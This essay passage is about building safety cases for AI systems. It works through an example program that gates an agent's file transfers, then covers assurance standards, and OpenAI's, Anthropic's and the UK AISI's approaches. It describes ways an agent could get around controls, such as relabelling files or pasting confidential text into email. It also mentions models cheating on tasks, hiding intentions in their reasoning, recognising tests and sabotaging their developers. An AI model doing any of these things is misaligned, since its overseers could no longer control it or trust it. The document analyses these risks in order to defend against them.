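Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage its files and has trained a small network to decide whether the agent may send a file outside the company. The network takes as input the file's confidentiality label (one of four), the type of recipient (one of five), the recipient's country (one of 200) and whether a manager has approved the transfer. The company distils the network into a short program and proves that the program never allows a confidential file to be sent without a manager's approval.

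The company might reasonably say that this program is aligned by construction. But confidential information could still leak, because the agent might paste the text of a file into an email. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim that nothing can leave the company without passing through the program. The proof about the program doesn't support that claim.

### A worked case for the file program

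The claim that the program is aligned by construction depends on the same five links as any other claim of this kind, and the company needs different evidence for each link.

| Link | Evidence for it | Strongest doubt | What would answer the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification says what we want | Security staff review the rule and apply it to past leaks | Someone may have copied confidential text into a file with the wrong label | Audit a random sample of files, and correct the labelling process if the audit finds errors |
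| The distilled model is what we think it is | An equivalence check against the network, and a person's reading of the program | The input that readers call "approved" might only record that someone asked for approval | Trace the input back to the software that sets it, and have a second reader predict the program's decisions before running it |
| The distilled model meets the specification | A proof, or a check of every possible input | The formal rule might differ from the written one, or the checker might have a bug | Have someone else write a second checker, and confirm that both reject deliberately faulty programs |
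| The artefact that runs is that same model | A digital fingerprint of the installed file | An update or a compiler bug might change what the program does | Run every possible input through the installed version after each update |
| The setting of use matches the assumptions | Logs of real requests, and attempts by testers to get files out | The agent might change a file's label before asking to send it | Remove the agent's permission to change labels, and test that it can't regain it |

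The program has only 4 × 5 × 200 × 2 = 8,000 possible inputs, so a computer can check them all almost instantly. This check removes most of the doubt about whether the program meets the formal rule. It doesn't help when a label is wrong, because the program still makes the correct decision for the label it receives.

The company needs the equivalence check mainly if it wants to cite the network's own record. A mechanistic proof would be more useful if the company kept the network running, since it might establish an upper limit on how often the network breaks the rule. Searches for misbehaviour are most valuable for the specification and the setting, where the company has no proof. An inability argument could separately support the claim that the agent isn't skilled enough to find a way around the program.

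### How the doubts add up

If a reviewer has 5% doubt about each of the five links and the doubts are independent, the reviewer can be about 77% confident that all five hold. Even if the doubts aren't independent, the figure is at least 75%, because the chance that at least one link fails can't exceed the sum of the five doubts. It would reach 95% only if the links always failed together, which might nearly be true if the main worry were that one careless team had done all the work.

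If the company removes all doubt about what the program is and whether it meets the specification, but leaves 5% doubt about each of the other three links, the lower limit on the reviewer's confidence rises from 75% to 85%, and better proofs can't raise it further. To be at least 99% confident regardless of how the doubts are related, the reviewer would need the five doubts to total no more than 1%, or an average of 0.2% each.

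These figures measure confidence in the argument, not the chance of harm, since the program may never let a confidential file out even if a link fails. But the doubt is very large compared with the objective that Buhl and colleagues use as an example, a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe per year. Suppose the argument has a 25% chance of being wrong. Even if there were no risk when it is right, the chance of a catastrophe when it is wrong would have to be below four in ten million per year to meet that objective. The developer would need other protections to bring the risk that low, and evidence that they would still work if the argument about construction failed.

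### Recording and defeating doubts

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for handling such doubts. An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case but can also cover other properties, such as security. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they write that these cases have worked well for traditional systems but poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

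They want the steps of an argument to be mainly deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The step from "the program meets its specification" to "confidential files won't leak" is not deductive. It becomes deductive if the company adds the premises that files can leave only through the program and that the specification forbids every leak that matters. These premises may be false, but a reviewer can now see them and ask for evidence.

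A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the argument. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) mentions two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as evidence that the program leaked a confidential file. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without suggesting that the claim is false. For example, if the checker turns out to have a bug, the program may still be correct, but the check is no longer good evidence.

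The company has to actively look for defeaters, including by writing counterclaims and whole countercases, which argue against the conclusion. For each one, it can defeat the doubt with further evidence, change the system to mitigate it, or accept it as a residual risk. Accepting the risk would be reasonable for the chance that a cosmic ray changes a value in memory just as the program makes a decision, but not for the chance that the agent relabels files, because an agent trying to complete a task has a reason to do that.

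*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim is that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, and the defeater is that it might not. The paper assumes, for illustration, that the remaining doubt is minor and that monitoring would detect an attack late rather than miss it. The method then lets the developer ignore the doubt when weighing the evidence. A doubt about whether monitoring could detect the attack at all would be much more serious.

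The paper also points out that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to decide how much confidence is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement, which is a good reason to be careful with the 75% figure. The reviewer's 5% doubts are judgements, and nobody has a record of how often arguments like this turn out to be wrong. The arithmetic is more useful for deciding which link needs more work than for deciding whether to deploy the model.

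A record of doubts is also useful when something changes. If the company later lets the agent organise files, and therefore edit their labels, the record will show which link no longer has support.

### How other industries grade evidence

Several industries have standards that require stronger evidence for stronger claims or more dangerous systems. *Common Criteria* is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The developer writes a security target, which states what the product must protect and under what assumptions. Evaluators then examine the product at one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). EAL1 requires basic functional testing, while EAL4 also requires evaluators to examine the design and some of the source code. At EAL7, the developer must describe the security policy and the high-level design formally and prove that they correspond. Evaluators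 still test the product and try to break into it.

The level indicates how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, not how secure it is. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002, but the evaluation assumed a non-hostile, well-managed group of users. That assumption was clearly false for any computer connected to the internet. A high level of assurance for a distilled model would be just as limited if its specification assumed that nobody would try to trick it.

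In aviation, DO-178C bases its requirements for software on how much damage a failure could do. Level A, for catastrophic failures, has 71 objectives, and level D, for minor ones, has 26. At the higher levels, engineers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. At level A, their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

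A supplement called DO-333 lets developers use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. They must justify the assumptions behind the analysis and the soundness of the proof method, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. They must also still run some tests on the flight computer. These conditions would make sense for a distilled model too, since they cover much of its trusted base.

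IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. At the highest of its four safety integrity levels, a system that operates continuously must average less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Establishing that with 95% confidence by testing alone would require about 34,000 years of failure-free running time. For software, the standard therefore recommends particular methods at each level, and it strongly recommends formal methods at the highest. This is a practical compromise, but using the recommended methods doesn't measure the failure rate. By Buhl and colleagues' criterion, a developer who uses them has evidence about the process and still needs an argument about the outcome.

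AI developers could immediately adopt several features of these standards. They could require stronger evidence where a failure would do more damage, use independent evaluators, state the assumptions behind each proof, and keep testing after the proof is complete. Tracing requirements to code would also work well for a readable program, although nobody can trace them to the individual weights of an ordinary network. If a reviewer of the file program found a line that matched no requirement, the company would have to explain or remove it.

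The levels themselves are much harder to transfer, because all three standards start from written requirements that engineers can test. The file program has such requirements. A chatbot told never to give harmful advice has a written rule, but evaluators couldn't trace it to particular parts of the model, and they would have to define harm before they could check it. A developer could seek a high level for one component that has a formal specification, but the rest of the model would need separate evidence.

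### What developers do now

OpenAI has recently begun using safety cases during training as well as before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks and strengthens behaviour that scores well. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) had already proposed that developers commit to writing safety cases at set milestones in development and deployment.

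The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines in more detail. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, and should track whether models recognise tests. They should also prevent automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions there. Other measures include isolating the model from the internet, keeping records that nobody can alter, and pausing a run automatically when monitors detect a serious problem. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model inside or outside the company.

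The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a good list in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. His criticism is fair, because a list of precautions becomes a safety case only when someone argues that those precautions are enough.

By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies heavily on isolation and other security measures during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Alignment and system-level controls become more important as access to the models widens. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, OpenAI's argument during training is mainly about control.

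OpenAI also signed agreements that month with four outside assessors. One is Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. As Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
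- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about training is the closest to alignment by construction, because it concerns how OpenAI made the models. Apollo will be able to examine selected training data, saved versions of models from different points in training, and records of how OpenAI intervened. But even if the claim is true, it rules out only one cause of misalignment. A model could still have learned deception from the text it was trained on before reinforcement learning, or it could break its specification without meaning to subvert anyone.

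Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are similar to safety cases. Its first, a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, concluded that there was a very low but not zero risk of the model sabotaging the company's work in ways that led to catastrophe. The argument combined tests of the model's behaviour, limits on what it could do undetected, and safeguards within the company. Anthropic did not claim that the way it had built the model guaranteed good behaviour.

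Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have written outlines of safety cases for others to develop. One concerns control, and argues that an agent could not smuggle data out of a company even if it tried. Another, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), is closer to alignment by construction. It imagines an agent trained through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who wins. The case depends on four claims:

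1. The agent has become good at debating.
2. Being good at debating means that it is mostly honest.
3. It will stay that way while in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

In this argument, the training method is the reason to expect honesty. But nobody has to extract or read a program, and the sketch relies on unsolved research problems. So far, neither company's published arguments nor the institute's sketches rely on a distilled model that anyone has checked against a specification.

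### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Critics such as Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argue that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A well-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. A safety case completed the year before had failed to identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

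A team distilling a network into a readable program could easily make the same kind of mistake. After months of work, the team may be too willing to accept an interpretation that fits its favourite examples. A proof checker keeps this bias out of the checking itself, but the bias can still affect the team's choice of specification, input domain and assumptions.

Buhl and colleagues accept that an adequate safety case is hard to produce and review, and that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. They note that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but practitioners may have the same bias. A better defence is that an explicit argument lets critics see which assumptions to question, while a bare statement that a model "passed our safety review" does not.

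Assurance 2.0 addresses the bias more directly by requiring a search for defeaters. The countercase is particularly useful if its author gets credit for finding faults. OpenAI's guidelines include a similar exercise called a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that the training run has gone wrong and explain why. The guidelines also require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. All three work for the company, and the research lead has an interest in the run going ahead, so outside reviewers are still important.

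Outside reviewers can raise only the doubts that their access lets them find. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that interviews with employees help reviewers find their blind spots. She adds that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

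Apollo can report that a restriction limited its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentions a serious doubt that Apollo can't confirm elsewhere, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, readers of Apollo's report will learn that something is missing but not what the doubt was.
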